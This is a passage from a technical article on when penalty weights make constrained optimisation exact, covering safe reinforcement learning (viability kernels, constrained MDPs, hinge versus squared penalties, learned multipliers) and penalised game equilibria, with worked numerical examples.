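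Without concavity, the multiplier can be far smaller than the penalty weight needed. Suppose a warehouse robot travels at a speed of x metres per second, where x is between 0 and 2, and collides with probability 0.02x. The collision probability must not exceed 0.02, so the robot may travel at up to 1 metre per second. Its utility rises steadily from 0 to 4 as the speed goes from 0 to 1, stays at 4 until 1.5, and then rises to 7 at top speed, because the robot can fit in an extra round of deliveries. Relaxing the limit slightly adds no utility, so the multiplier is 0 and any positive penalty weight M seems to be enough. But at top speed the robot gains 3 in utility and exceeds the limit by 0.02, so it will break the limit at any M below 3/0.02 = 150.

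The correct threshold looks at large violations as well as small ones. It is the greatest value of

(v(c + e) − v(c))/e

over all possible excesses e. In a concave problem the smallest excesses give the greatest ratio, which is the multiplier. For the robot, the greatest ratio comes from the largest excess. The same is true of the shipping company if it can't randomise, and its threshold is then 400 instead of 210.5.

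Finding that ratio may again mean solving the whole problem, but Ba and Pang prove a bound that needs only two constants. The first, Lip, is a Lipschitz constant of the utility function, which means that two choices a distance d apart differ in utility by at most Lip · d. The second, γ, comes from an error bound, which guarantees that a choice at distance d from the nearest permitted choice exceeds the limit by at least γd.

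Any weight M above Lip/γ is then enough. Moving from a forbidden choice to the nearest permitted one, a distance d away, loses at most Lip · d in utility and saves at least Mγd in penalty. If M is greater than Lip/γ, the saving exceeds the loss, so no forbidden choice can be optimal. For the robot, the steepest part of the utility function rises by 6 per metre per second, so Lip = 6. Each metre per second above the permitted speed adds 0.02 to the excess, so γ = 0.02 and the bound is 300, twice the true threshold.

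If the failure loss is convex, slack can also give the error bound. Suppose one choice has slack s, no two choices are more than D apart, and the decision-maker is at a point where the loss exceeds the limit by e. Moving a fraction e/(e + s) of the way towards the choice with slack brings the loss back within the limit, and the distance moved is at most De/s. So γ is at least s/D, and a weight above Lip · D/s is enough. This bound is never smaller than Δu/s, since utility can't vary by more than Lip · D, but it doesn't require utility to be concave. Standing still gives the robot a slack of 0.02 and D is 2, so this cruder bound is 600.

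All of these results compare the best choices overall, which a decision-maker who improves a plan in small steps may never reach. Janesch and Santos warn that practical algorithms usually find only local optima, and they give small examples. In a variant of one, the failure loss |x³ − x + 1| must be zero, which happens only at x ≈ −1.325. A decision-maker who starts at x = 1 and reduces the loss in small steps stops at x ≈ 0.577, where the loss is still about 0.615. Multiplying the loss by a larger M makes the slope steeper but doesn't move this local minimum.

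In another of their examples, the decision-maker wants to maximise |x| to the power 1.5, with x required to be between 0 and 1, and the penalty is M times the square of any violation. The best permitted choice is x = 1. But the penalised problem also has a local optimum at x = −9/(16M²), just outside the permitted range. As M grows, this optimum approaches x = 0, the worst permitted choice.

### When every finite weight is too small

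Suppose that each unit of excess brings one unit of utility, and the penalty is M times the square of the excess. The decision-maker then maximises

x − Mx², over x ≥ 0.

With the squared penalty, the slope is 1 − 2Mx, so the best choice is x = 1/(2M). The excess is 0.01 at M = 50 and 0.001 at M = 500, but never zero. A hinge penalty removes it at any M above 1. The squared penalty fails because its slope is zero at the limit, so a very small violation is barely penalized. Han and Mangasarian make this precise by applying a function Q to the size of the excess. In the convex case, the threshold weight is the dual norm of the multipliers divided by the slope of Q at zero. For Q(t) = t² that slope is 0, so no finite weight is enough unless the multipliers are all zero. Adding a linear term, as in Q(t) = t + t², makes the penalty exact.

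A squared penalty can need a much larger weight than a hinge penalty. With a multiplier λ and a weight M, a squared penalty leaves an excess of roughly λ/(2M). The shipping company has a multiplier of 210.5 and a limit of 0.01. Under a squared penalty, it still takes the fast route every time until M passes about 10,500, and reducing the excess to 0.001 takes a weight of about 105,000. The hinge penalty removes the excess at a weight of 211.

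The squared penalty is nevertheless the older of the two. Courant used it in a 1941 lecture, published in 1943 as *Variational Methods for the Solution of Problems of Equilibrium and Vibrations*. He considered a stretched membrane with a free edge and added an energy term, a weight times the squared displacement of the edge. He observed that as the weight grows, the membrane behaves more and more like one with a clamped edge. In his equations the displacement at the edge equals the membrane's slope there divided by the weight, so it shrinks as the weight grows, just as 1/(2M) shrinks with M. Courant did not regard this as a defect, since in physics "rigid constraints are only idealized limiting cases of very large restoring forces".

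A squared penalty is also smooth, which has practical value. A penalty that depends only on the excess can't be both smooth and exact if the multiplier is positive, because its slope must be zero inside the limit and at least λ/M just outside it. Other designs can be both because they use more information about the problem. Janesch and Santos credit the first smooth exact penalties to Roger Fletcher, for equality constraints, and to Torkel Glad and Elijah Polak, for inequalities, but describe such functions as considerably more complex. Smooth and nonsmooth exact penalties developed separately for years, and "exact" did not always mean the same thing. Di Pillo and Grippo's *Exact Penalty Functions in Constrained Optimization Problems* (1989) gave formal definitions of exactness and conditions that cover both kinds.

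A penalty with a positive slope can still fail if the first bit of risk is extremely valuable. Consider

√x − Mx, over x ≥ 0,

where x is the failure loss and the limit is zero. The slope of √x is 1/(2√x), which grows without bound as x approaches zero. However large M is, a small enough risk is therefore worth taking, and the best one is x = 1/(4M²). None of the earlier bounds applies. There is no Lipschitz constant because the utility function is infinitely steep at zero, there is no slack because no choice has a failure loss below zero, and the multiplier is infinite.

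This is the previous example with x = y², which turns √x − Mx into y − My². So a linear penalty can behave like a squared one if the failure loss is flat near zero, which is common in systems with backups. Suppose a machine fails only if two independent parts both fail, and the owner saves an amount proportional to y by letting each part fail with probability y. The machine then fails with probability y², so a linear penalty gives y − My², and the owner always skimps a little on maintenance. The resulting failure probability is 1/(4M²), or 0.000025 at M = 100. It falls quickly as M grows, so the loss of exactness may matter little here.

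These cases violate calmness, a condition that R. Tyrrell Rockafellar proposed. A problem is calm at a solution if relaxing the limit slightly raises utility by at most some fixed multiple of the relaxation. Burke proves that a constrained solution is a local optimum of the penalised problem at some finite weight if and only if the problem is calm there. In the concave case, local optima are also global, so calmness determines whether some finite weight makes the solution a global optimum.

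Burke cites a theorem by Frank Clarke that, under mild conditions, the problem is calm for almost every limit near the chosen one. With a single limit, this is because loosening the limit never lowers the best available utility, v, and a function that never decreases has a finite slope at almost every point. In the example with √x, a hinge penalty works for every limit c above zero, but its weight must exceed the multiplier 1/(2√c), which is 5 for a limit of 0.01, 50 for a limit of 0.0001 and 5000 for a limit of 0.00000001.

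## Penalising failure in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts over many steps, and a failure can come long after the choice that caused it. At each step the agent observes a state, such as a robot's position and speed, and takes an action that brings a reward and leads to a new state. A policy is a rule that gives the agent an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Choosing a policy is a single decision, so the bounds from the previous section still apply. But delay can make the required weight enormous, and a neural network may be unable to represent the policy that is best in theory, or training may fail to find it.

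### A finite penalty for avoidable failures

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) studies an agent that must never enter a given set of states, the failure set. The agent has to look more than one step ahead, because failure may become inevitable before it happens. A car that travels at 20 metres per second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. If there is a wall 30 metres ahead, the car is not yet in the failure set, but it will hit the wall even if it brakes immediately.

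The viability kernel is the set of states from which some policy avoids failure forever. An agent that starts in the kernel and never leaves it is safe. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) approaches the kernel through a series of larger sets. The first contains the states from which the agent can stay safe for one more step, the second those from which it can stay safe for two, and so on. Each set lies inside the one before, and they shrink towards the kernel.

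Rewards count for less the later they come. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the agent's return is r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + …, where r_t is the reward at step t. The penalty shrinks in the same way. If the agent fails at step t, the failure loss L is γᵗ, and if it never fails, L is zero. The agent maximises its return minus M · L.

Massiani and colleagues prove that some finite M makes this penalty exact. Above that weight, every optimal policy is safe and achieves the highest return any safe policy can. They assume that rewards are bounded, that each action has a predictable result, and that an agent outside the kernel fails within some fixed number of steps, T. An agent outside the kernel therefore incurs a penalty of at least Mγ^T, and a large enough M makes every state there worth less than any state inside. Safe policies incur no penalty, so increasing M beyond the threshold does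 not change the values of states inside the kernel.

This is the finite-options bound Δu/δ in another form. Here the utility range Δu is the largest possible difference in return. A safe policy has zero loss and an unsafe one has a loss of at least γ^T, so the relevant loss gap δ is γ^T.

A fixed T always exists if the number of states is finite. An agent outside the kernel can't visit the same state twice before failing, because it could then repeat the loop forever and never fail. Smooth models of motion in continuous time may have no such T. Suppose an object moves away from an edge at a speed in metres per second equal to its distance from the edge in metres, and fails one metre out. It takes 6.9 seconds to fail if it starts a millimetre past the edge and 13.8 seconds if it starts a thousandth of a millimetre past it. The time grows without limit as the starting point gets closer to the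 edge. Massiani and colleagues reply that such models are usually inaccurate that close to the edge, and that a bound on the time to failure is often realistic.

### The cost of delay

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, so returns range from 0 to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. In the worst case, the safe policy earns 0 and the unsafe one earns 100. If failure comes 100 steps after the unsafe choice, the penalty M is multiplied by 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.366, so M must exceed 100/0.366, or about 273. If failure comes 500 steps later, M must exceed about 15,200. The required penalty doubles with every additional 69 steps of delay.

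These numbers assume that the agent keeps collecting rewards after it fails. If failure ends the run, the agent collects at most 63.4 in the first 100 steps, and a penalty of about 173 is enough. The formula in *Safe Value Functions* gives 177 for T = 100 because it counts the 100 steps from the first state outside the kernel and allows a reward in the step of failure.

A more patient agent discounts the penalty less, but it also has more reward to gain from misbehaving.

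| Steps between the unsafe choice and failure | Penalty needed, discount factor 0.99 | Penalty needed, discount factor 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1000 |
| 100 | 273 | 1105 |
| 500 | 15,220 | 1649 |

In general M must exceed 1/((1 − γ)γ^T), which is smallest when γ = T/(T + 1). This value of γ is about 0.99 for a delay of 100 steps and about 0.998 for 500 steps. Designers can't choose γ just to minimise this bound, though, because γ also affects which safe policy is best.

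The worst case occurs in an example from Massiani and colleagues, in which a robot on a shelf loses one unit of reward per unit of time until it reaches the far end, and gains one per unit of time while it falls off the near edge. Their formula gives exactly the penalty needed here. With the discounting and speeds in their plots, that penalty is 4.4 if the fall lasts 1 unit of time and 295 if it lasts 5.

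The required penalty also depends on the reward function. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that must reach a stable orbit without crashing or drifting out of radio range. When they rewarded only the goal state, any positive penalty was enough. When they gave a reward of 1 for being near the right height at any speed, the satellite could earn rewards while already bound to fail, and the penalty had to be 111. When they instead subtracted reward for high speeds and for thrust, some safe states became unattractive and the required penalty rose to 136.

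It helps to apply the penalty as soon as failure becomes inevitable, if the designer can recognise that moment. In the example with rewards between 0 and 1, a penalty just over 100 is then enough, even if the failure is 500 steps away. For the car, this means applying the penalty as soon as its stopping distance exceeds the distance to the wall.

### When every action carries some risk

The theorem assumes that nothing happens by chance. Massiani and colleagues expect it to extend to random systems if the kernel contains only states from which the agent can avoid failure despite any disturbance. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines its kernel this way, with an adversary choosing the disturbances. But this kernel is empty if every action can lead to failure. In that case, Massiani and colleagues recommend a limit on risk and expect penalties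 to make the agent's behaviour worse.

For example, a machine can either run or stand idle at each step. Running earns 1 and carries a failure probability of 0.001, while idling earns nothing and carries a failure probability of 0.0001. The machine returns to service immediately after a failure. With a discount factor of 0.99, always running earns 100 and causes 0.1 discounted failures on average, while always idling earns nothing and causes 0.01. Running instead of idling for one step earns 1 and adds 0.0009 to the expected number of failures, so with a linear penalty of M per failure, the machine always runs if M is below 1/0.0009, or about 1111, and never runs if M is above it. An owner who can tolerate 0.04 discounted failures wants the machine to run some of the time.

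One option is to weaken the definition of safety. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a kernel of states from which some policy stays safe with high probability for a limited number of steps. Another option is to impose the limit of 0.04 directly, which makes the problem a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP).

### Constrained Markov decision processes

A CMDP with finitely many states and actions is a linear programme, although not in terms of the policy itself. Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out the standard version, in which the unknowns are how often the agent takes each action in each state. Let x(s, a) be the expected number of times that it takes action a in state s, with later steps discounted. Let r(s, a) be the reward and ℓ(s, a) the failure loss of that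 action. The programme is

maximise Σ r(s, a) · x(s, a)

subject to Σ ℓ(s, a) · x(s, a) ≤ c,

with every x(s, a) at least zero. For each state s, the frequencies must also satisfy

Σ_a x(s, a) = μ(s) + γ Σ_s′,a′ P(s | s′, a′) · x(s′, a′).

Here μ(s) is the probability of starting in s, and P(s | s′, a′) is the probability of moving there from s′ after action a′. Under the equation, the agent can act in a state only as often as it arrives there. The solution gives a policy that chooses a in s with probability x(s, a) divided by the total for state s.

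The machine has only one state, so its frequencies only have to add up to 100. The limit requires 0.001 · x(run) + 0.0001 · x(idle) ≤ 0.04. The best solution is x(run) = 33.3 and x(idle) = 66.7, so the machine runs with probability 1/3 at each step and earns 33.3. Ma and colleagues also mention picking the most frequent action in each state. That works when the best policy is deterministic, but here it would leave the machine idle forever.

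An optimal policy needs to randomise in at most one state, between two actions, however large the problem is. This is because a linear programme always has an optimal solution at a corner, where the number of positive unknowns is at most the number of constraints, and the constraints here are one equation per state and one limit.

The programme requires the transition probabilities P, which a learning agent usually has to estimate. Ma and colleagues therefore increase the failure loss of each action by an amount that reflects the uncertainty about its results. This penalty tightens the constraint instead of replacing it. They prove that if the increase is large enough, a policy that meets the limit in the estimated model also meets it in reality with high probability.

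The programme is linear, so strong duality holds. This means that for some multiplier λ, the maximum of return − λ(L − c) over all policies equals the best return under the limit. For the machine, λ is about 1111. With this multiplier, the extra reward from running equals the penalty for the extra failures, so every policy has the same value, 1111 × 0.03 = 33.3.

Even with strong duality, the linear penalty doesn't single out the constrained optimum, because at λ that optimum only ties with the extremes, as with the shipping company's two routes. Massiani and colleagues conclude from a similar example that penalties alone are ill-suited to tasks that allow some risk.

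Redesigning the reward doesn't help either. When an agent maximises an expected total of rewards that depend only on the current state and action, some deterministic policy is always optimal, so no such reward function can make a randomised policy the only optimum. A limit of zero avoids this difficulty because it removes the actions that lead out of the viability kernel, which leaves an ordinary decision problem with a deterministic solution.

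A hinge penalty on the total expected loss does single out the right policy. At M = 1200, running a third of the time scores 33.3, while running all the time scores only 100 − 1200 × 0.06 = 28.

### A hinge penalty on a neural network

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, brought the hinge penalty to deep reinforcement learning. Their algorithm, P3O, builds on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular method that improves a policy in small steps and ignores the apparent benefit of larger ones. In each round P3O minimises

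−(estimated gain in reward) + κ · Σ max(0, estimated failure loss − limit),

where the sum runs over the limits and κ is the penalty weight.

In their exactness theorem, the threshold for κ is the largest multiplier, as in the previous section for penalties that add the excesses. But the proof has a gap, because it assumes that the constrained optimum is still the best choice overall when the constraint is replaced by a penalty on failures weighted by the multiplier. This follows from the linear programme when all policies in a finite problem are allowed, but it need not hold for P3O, which chooses the weights of a neural network.

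Suppose the machine's network can represent only deterministic policies, so the machine either always runs or never runs. Under the limit of 0.04, it must stay idle. But at M = 1200, which is above the multiplier for the full set of policies, always running still scores 28, while idling scores 0. Idling scores higher only when M exceeds 100/0.06, or about 1667. With a real network, nobody knows which policies are missing, so nobody can calculate how much larger M must be.

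Even if the network can represent the best policy, training may stop at a local optimum. P3O also evaluates each new policy using data from the old one. Zhang and colleagues bound the resulting error by a constant times κm√δ, where m is the number of limits and δ measures how far the new policy has moved from the old. If κ is ten times larger, keeping the same bound requires a δ a hundred times smaller, and therefore much smaller training steps.

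Noisy estimates also make the result depend on the penalty weight κ, even though the hinge penalty is exact in theory. Suppose the estimated excess over the limit has normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ. The hinge penalty has slope κ when the estimate is positive and zero otherwise, so its average slope is κ times the probability of a positive estimate. The policy settles where this average equals the multiplier λ. If κ is twice λ, the policy settles exactly at the limit. If κ is ten times λ, it settles 1.28σ below the limit, and if κ is only 1.25 times λ, it settles 0.84σ above.

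The theorem in *Safe Value Functions* doesn't cover neural networks either. It relies on the penalty not changing the values inside the viability kernel. A network estimates all values with the same weights, so a huge penalty outside the kernel can distort its estimates inside the kernel. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty is enough in this case.

Some theorems cover the training process, but under restrictive assumptions. Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, study an agent that must explore its environment as evenly as possible while meeting a limit. They subtract from the objective a weight β times the square of any excess over the limit. The problem is concave in the frequencies x(s, a) but not in the policy's parameters, a property they call hidden convexity. If each state and action has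 its own parameter and the agent can start in any state, every set of frequencies corresponds to one set of parameters, so gradient training can't get stuck at a bad local optimum.

Wolf and colleagues' guarantee applies to the last policy that training produces. Earlier guarantees for this problem applied only to the average over all rounds of training, which is much weaker. If the failure loss alternates between 0 and 0.08, its average meets a limit of 0.04, but every second policy exceeds that limit. Averaging the networks' weights doesn't solve this, because the averaged network may behave like none of the originals. Since the penalty is squared, Wolf and colleagues guarantee only that the violation is small, and making it smaller requires a larger β. They tested the method in a grid world that fits the theory and in two continuous-control tasks that the theory doesn't cover.

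Popular training methods can also make an exact penalty asymptotic. Soft actor-critic, for example, rewards a policy for its entropy, meaning how random it is, so that the agent keeps exploring. A setting called the temperature, α, controls the size of this reward. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, prove that no finite penalty is then exact, because the optimal policy gives every action a positive probability. Suppose an unsafe action earns 5 more than a safe one and causes immediate failure. The agent chooses it with probability

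1/(1 + exp((M − 5)/α)).

To bring this down to 0.001, M must be 11.9 at a temperature of 1 and 74 at a temperature of 10.

The most likely action is safe at any M above 5. In longer problems too, a finite penalty provably makes the policy's most likely action in each state safe. A designer can therefore train with randomness and then deploy only the most likely actions. Training with randomness also teaches the agent to avoid states with few safe actions. In tests on a simulated pendulum and a hopping robot, policies trained at higher temperatures withstood more interference with their actions, but at high temperatures the hopping robot sometimes learned to stand still.

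### Penalties and multipliers in experiments

The main alternative to a fixed weight is a learned multiplier, which rises while the failure loss is above the limit and falls while it is below. Multipliers tend to lag behind the policy. By the time the failure loss is back within the limit, the multiplier has usually grown too large, so the policy becomes overcautious until the multiplier falls again.

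The two approaches are closely related. Suppose that, for a fixed policy, the multiplier can take any value from 0 to M and always takes the one that maximises λ(L − c). The multiplier is then 0 below the limit and M above it, which gives the hinge penalty M · max(0, L − c). *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this abrupt switch happens even when the agent knows its failure loss exactly. Subtracting a small multiple of λ² from this objective makes the multiplier rise smoothly from zero, but the penalty is then squared as long as λ stays below its maximum, so smoothing again loses exactness.

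Fixed hinge penalties did better than learned multipliers in early comparisons. Zhang and colleagues tested P3O, which uses a fixed hinge penalty, on a simulated four-legged robot that was rewarded for moving around a wide circle but had to stay in a smaller area, with a cost limit of 50. P3O achieved a reward of 254 at a cost of 46, while PPO with a learned multiplier achieved 190 at a cost of 28, well below the limit. In another task, where a robot collects apples and avoids bombs, P3O achieved a reward of 4.57, compared with 3.49 for the multiplier method, but its average cost of 0.51 was slightly above the limit of 0.5.

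*SafeRL-Kit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared the methods on simulated driving, where the goal was to have no unsafe steps. In one task, a car had to stay below 1.5 metres per second. A hinge penalty with a fixed weight of 5 earned a reward of 685 with an average of 5.4 unsafe steps per run, while a learned multiplier earned 566 with 7.3. In a task with traffic and obstacles, both reached the destination in about three quarters of runs, but the penalty had 4.3 unsafe steps per run and the multiplier 9.2. Once the penalty weight was large enough, increasing it further barely changed the results, whereas the multiplier's results were sensitive to how quickly it adjusted. The fixed penalty never removed unsafe steps entirely, although an exact penalty should do so if a policy with no unsafe steps exists.

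*A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024) compared fixed linear weights with a learned multiplier. Weights of 0.1 and 0.2 led to frequent violations, and the learned multiplier led to the fewest.

Recent work has mostly focused on making multipliers steadier. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) adjusts the multiplier with an engineering controller that estimates and compensates for disturbances. This reduced oscillations in simulations.

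CSPO, an algorithm by Belouadah and colleagues, combines a multiplier with a penalty. When the policy exceeds the limit by g, CSPO adds αg/‖∇g‖² to the multiplier, where ‖∇g‖ measures how steeply the excess changes with the network's weights and α is a setting between 0 and 1. If g is 10, the nearest safe weights are about 10/2 = 5 units away when the steepness is 2, but only about 0.5 units away when it is 20, so the same push would overshoot. Dividing by the square of the steepness adapts the push to the distance. The extra term disappears at the limit, so the multiplier alone holds the policy there, and the squared penalty doesn't need an infinite weight.

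Belouadah and colleagues tested CSPO against eleven other algorithms on nine simulated tasks, with a cost limit of 25 and five training runs each. The table shows the average return for four tasks, with the cost in brackets. PPO-Lag uses only a multiplier, and APPO adds a squared penalty that doesn't account for steepness. The last column shows a pure penalty method from *Exterior Penalty Policy Optimization with Penalty Metric Network under Constraints* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2024).

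| Task | PPO-Lag | APPO | CSPO | Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (walking) | 3134 (24.3) | 2961 (24.5) | 3232 (24.5) | 2755 (13.9) |
| HalfCheetah (running) | 1841 (24.6) | 1771 (23.1) | 2008 (15.5) | 2102 (10.9) |
| Hopper (hopping) | 607 (22.6) | 1230 (23.6) | 1692 (7.1) | 1340 (12.1) |
| PointGoal (navigation) | 21.8 (22.0) | 23.1 (24.3) | 23.8 (23.7) | 20.2 (24.6) |

CSPO had the highest return within the limit on all four navigation tasks, but some margins are small compared with the variation between runs. On HalfCheetah, FOCOPS, another multiplier-based method, had the highest return of any method in the table, at 2871. On Hopper, P3O had a return of 1255 at a cost of 24.4. That return is well below CSPO's but about twice PPO-Lag's. The results also depend on tuning, since Belouadah and colleagues set α to 0.85 for the walking and running tasks and 0.3 for navigation.

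Gao and colleagues' method used only about half of the allowed cost on the three movement tasks in the table. Their penalty is linear for small violations and squared for large ones, and they prove that the linear version is exact. To make training smoother, however, their program replaces the hinge max(0, z), where z is the excess over the limit, with log(1 + exp(z)). This function is 0.69 at the limit and still positive below it, so the agent is penalised even after it has met the requirement. That may be why it gave up reward to be safer than required.

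## When penalised equilibria reach the constrained equilibria

If the other players' strategies are fixed, each player faces a single-agent penalised problem, and the earlier bounds on the penalty weight M apply. But the other players also respond to M, and their responses can change which replies meet a player's safety limit. A hinge penalty still reproduces the constrained game if each player can meet the safety limit by some margin, whatever the others do.

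Since s now stands for slack, let x be a profile, x_i the strategy of player i and x_−i the strategies of everyone else.

### The excess shrinks as the weight grows

Call a reply permitted if it keeps the player's failure loss at or below c, given what the others do. Suppose every player always has a permitted reply. Let x be an equilibrium of the penalised game, and let e_i be the amount by which player i exceeds the limit there. Player i could switch to a permitted reply t and pay no penalty. Because x is an equilibrium, the switch doesn't pay:

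u_i(x) − M · e_i ≥ u_i(t, x_−i).

Therefore

e_i ≤ (u_i(x) − u_i(t, x_−i))/M ≤ Δu/M,

where Δu is now the largest utility range of any player. As with a single decision-maker, utilities and losses may have any shape. For the two operators, whose utility range is 3, a weight of 3000 keeps each plant's failure probability within 0.001 of the limit.

If a player has no permitted reply, no penalty can bring that player within the limit. The same argument then shows only that the player's excess is at most Δu/M above the smallest excess available.

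### Where the equilibria converge

A profile that barely breaks the limit may still be far from any constrained equilibrium, so a designer needs more than the bound on the excess. Assume that utilities and losses are continuous and that each player's strategy set is closed and bounded. Let the weights M_1, M_2, … grow without bound, and suppose that penalised equilibria xᵏ at the weights M_k converge to a profile x*. The excesses go to zero, so x* meets every limit.

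The proof must still show that no player has a better permitted reply at x*. Let t be a permitted reply for player i at x*. When the others play xᵏ_−i instead of x*_−i, t may slightly violate the constraint, so the proof can't simply compare xᵏ with t. It needs lower hemicontinuity, also called lower semicontinuity. Bongarti and Hintermüller (2025), in *Structure versus regularity of set-valued maps in convex generalized Nash equilibrium problems*, state this condition in terms of sequences: whenever the others' strategies converge, every reply permitted at the limit is the limit of replies permitted along the sequence. This means the set of permitted replies doesn't suddenly grow at the limit.

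Under this condition, there are replies t_k that converge to t, each permitted against xᵏ_−i. Since xᵏ is an equilibrium,

u_i(xᵏ) ≥ u_i(xᵏ) − M_k · e_iᵏ ≥ u_i(t_k, xᵏ_−i).

Letting k go to infinity gives u_i(x*) ≥ u_i(t, x*_−i). So t is no improvement, and x* is a constrained equilibrium.

Without the condition, the conclusion can fail. Suppose two neighbouring warehouses store chemicals that are dangerous only in combination. Each chooses an amount x_i between 0 and 1 and earns u_i = x_i. Both face a failure probability of 0.05 + 0.1x_1x_2, and the limit is 0.05, so at least one warehouse must be empty. The constrained equilibria are (1, 0) and (0, 1). For M above 10, both are also equilibria of the penalised game, but so is the profile where each warehouse stores 10/M. There, each extra unit stored would earn 1 and add M · 0.1 · 10/M = 1 to the expected penalty, so neither warehouse gains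 by changing its amount. As M grows, this third equilibrium approaches (0, 0), which isn't a constrained equilibrium because a warehouse whose neighbour is empty may store any amount and earns most by filling up. If the neighbour stores even a small amount, the warehouse must stay empty.

Slack prevents such jumps when each player's failure loss is convex in that player's own strategy. If some reply z has a loss strictly below c at x*, then a mixture of t with a little of z also has a loss strictly below c. The mixture stays permitted when the others' strategies change slightly, and the share of z can be smaller the closer those strategies are to x*_−i.

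The convergence argument also proves that constrained equilibria exist. If utilities are concave and losses convex in each player's own strategy, the penalised score is continuous and concave in that strategy, so the penalised game has an equilibrium at every M. Some sequence of these equilibria converges, and its limit is a constrained equilibrium. Older proofs apply a fixed-point theorem to the constrained game directly. Facchinei and Kanzow's survey gives a version of Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu's 1954 theorem, which requires that the sets of permitted replies not grow or shrink suddenly. Rosen (1965), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*, proved existence for games in which both payoffs and constraints may depend on everyone's strategies.

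Lower hemicontinuity is hard to check when strategies are whole functions, as in energy markets where differential equations describe the flow of gas through pipes. To prove that equilibria exist, Bongarti and Hintermüller propose replacing it with the condition that the set of all pairs of a profile and a permitted combination of replies to it is convex. Their theorem also assumes that some profile is permitted for everyone, but players still need permitted replies to whatever the others might do. Suppose player 1 may choose any number from 0 to 1 and wants the largest, while player 2 may choose any number from 0 to 1 if x_1 is at most 1/2 and has no permitted reply otherwise. The set of pairs is convex and many profiles are permitted for both, but player 1 always chooses 1, which leaves player 2 with no permitted reply, so there is no equilibrium.

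### A finite weight for every player

Now suppose that each player can mix or average strategies, and that utilities are concave and losses convex in the player's own strategy. Suppose also that, whatever strategies x_−i the others play, player i has a safe reply z with a loss of at most c − s, where s is the slack. Then the penalised game and the constrained game have the same equilibria for every M above Δu/s.

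The proof mixes a violating reply with the safe one. Let t be any reply that exceeds the limit by e > 0, and let

y = (1 − θ)t + θz, where θ = e/(e + s).

Because the loss is convex, the loss of y is at most

(1 − θ)(c + e) + θ(c − s) = c,

so y is permitted. Because utility is concave, y has a utility of at least (1 − θ)u_i(t) + θu_i(z), which is at least u_i(t) − θΔu. Since θ is less than e/s and M is greater than Δu/s, it follows that

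u_i(y) ≥ u_i(t) − θΔu > u_i(t) − M · e.

The left-hand side is the penalised score of y, which incurs no penalty, and the right-hand side is the penalised score of t. So every violating reply scores less than some permitted reply.

In a penalised equilibrium, no player uses a violating reply, because switching to the corresponding y would raise that player's score. All players are therefore within the limit and incur no penalty. Each player's strategy is at least as good as every permitted reply, so the profile is a constrained equilibrium.

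Conversely, in a constrained equilibrium, each player's strategy is at least as good as every permitted reply, including every possible y, so it scores higher than every violating reply. No player gains by deviating, which makes the profile a penalised equilibrium.

The bound Δu/s is the same as for one decision-maker, but Δu and s must now hold whatever the other players do. Finite games with mixed strategies satisfy the assumptions on shape automatically, because expected utility and expected loss are linear in a player's own probabilities. They only need each player to have a strategy that guarantees the slack, such as shutting down a machine. The hinge must still apply to the expected loss of the whole mixture. If a player faces several limits and z stays below all of them by s, the proof works with e as the largest excess, whether the penalty is the sum of the excesses, their maximum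 or the square root of the sum of their squares.

### The two operators

In the two-plant game, operator i earns 3x_i from cutting corners and runs a failure risk of 0.1x_i + 0.02x_j, with a limit of 0.05. An operator who cuts no corners has a risk of at most 0.02, even if the neighbour chooses 1. The slack is therefore 0.03, and any weight above 3/0.03 = 100 is guaranteed to work.

The true threshold is lower. Above the limit, an extra unit of corner-cutting earns 3 and adds 0.1M to the penalty, so an operator stops exactly at the limit when M is greater than 30. The best reply is then

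x_i = (0.05 − 0.02x_j)/0.1 = 0.5 − 0.2x_j.

Subtracting one operator's equation from the other's gives x_1 − x_2 = 0.2(x_1 − x_2), so x_1 = x_2. Solving x = 0.5 − 0.2x then gives x = 5/12, or about 0.417. Each plant has a risk of 0.12 · 5/12 = 0.05, exactly the limit, and each operator earns 1.25. Below a penalty weight of 30, both operators choose 1. At exactly 30, they are indifferent between stopping at the limit and going further, so (5/12, 5/12) and (1, 1) are both equilibria.

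The guaranteed threshold is too high because it combines the worst cases for utility and slack. If the neighbour chooses x_j, the operator's best permitted choice earns 1.5 − 0.6x_j more than the safe choice, whose slack is 0.05 − 0.02x_j, so the gain is always 30 times the slack.

With a linear penalty, the operators' choices also change at a weight of 30, but above it they drop to 0, because an extra unit of corner-cutting adds 0.1M to the penalty whether or not the plant is within the limit. Each operator gives up the remaining 1.25 of utility to eliminate a risk the regulator was willing to allow.

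### Separate thresholds and a common one

As Ba and Pang point out, a player's threshold depends on the rivals' strategies. Even if each of those strategies requires only a finite weight, there may be no finite weight that is enough for all of them. We therefore can't always find a sufficient weight for each player and use the largest.

In the warehouse example, if the neighbour stores x_2, the first warehouse stays within the limit when M is above 10/x_2. This threshold is 20 for x_2 = 0.5 and 1000 for x_2 = 0.01. If x_2 = 0, nothing is forbidden and any weight works. But the unsafe equilibrium moves as M grows. At a weight of 1000, each warehouse stores 0.01, the amount at which that weight leaves the other indifferent. The excess at this equilibrium is 10/M², which is tiny but never zero.

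Ba and Pang's Proposition 3 gives two ways to establish exactness. The simpler one is to check whether every player meets the limit at the penalised equilibrium, which is a constrained equilibrium if and only if they all do. The penalty is zero for every permitted reply, so a player who is within the limit and has no better reply in the penalised game has none in the constrained game either. This check requires computing a penalised equilibrium, but not knowing the threshold.

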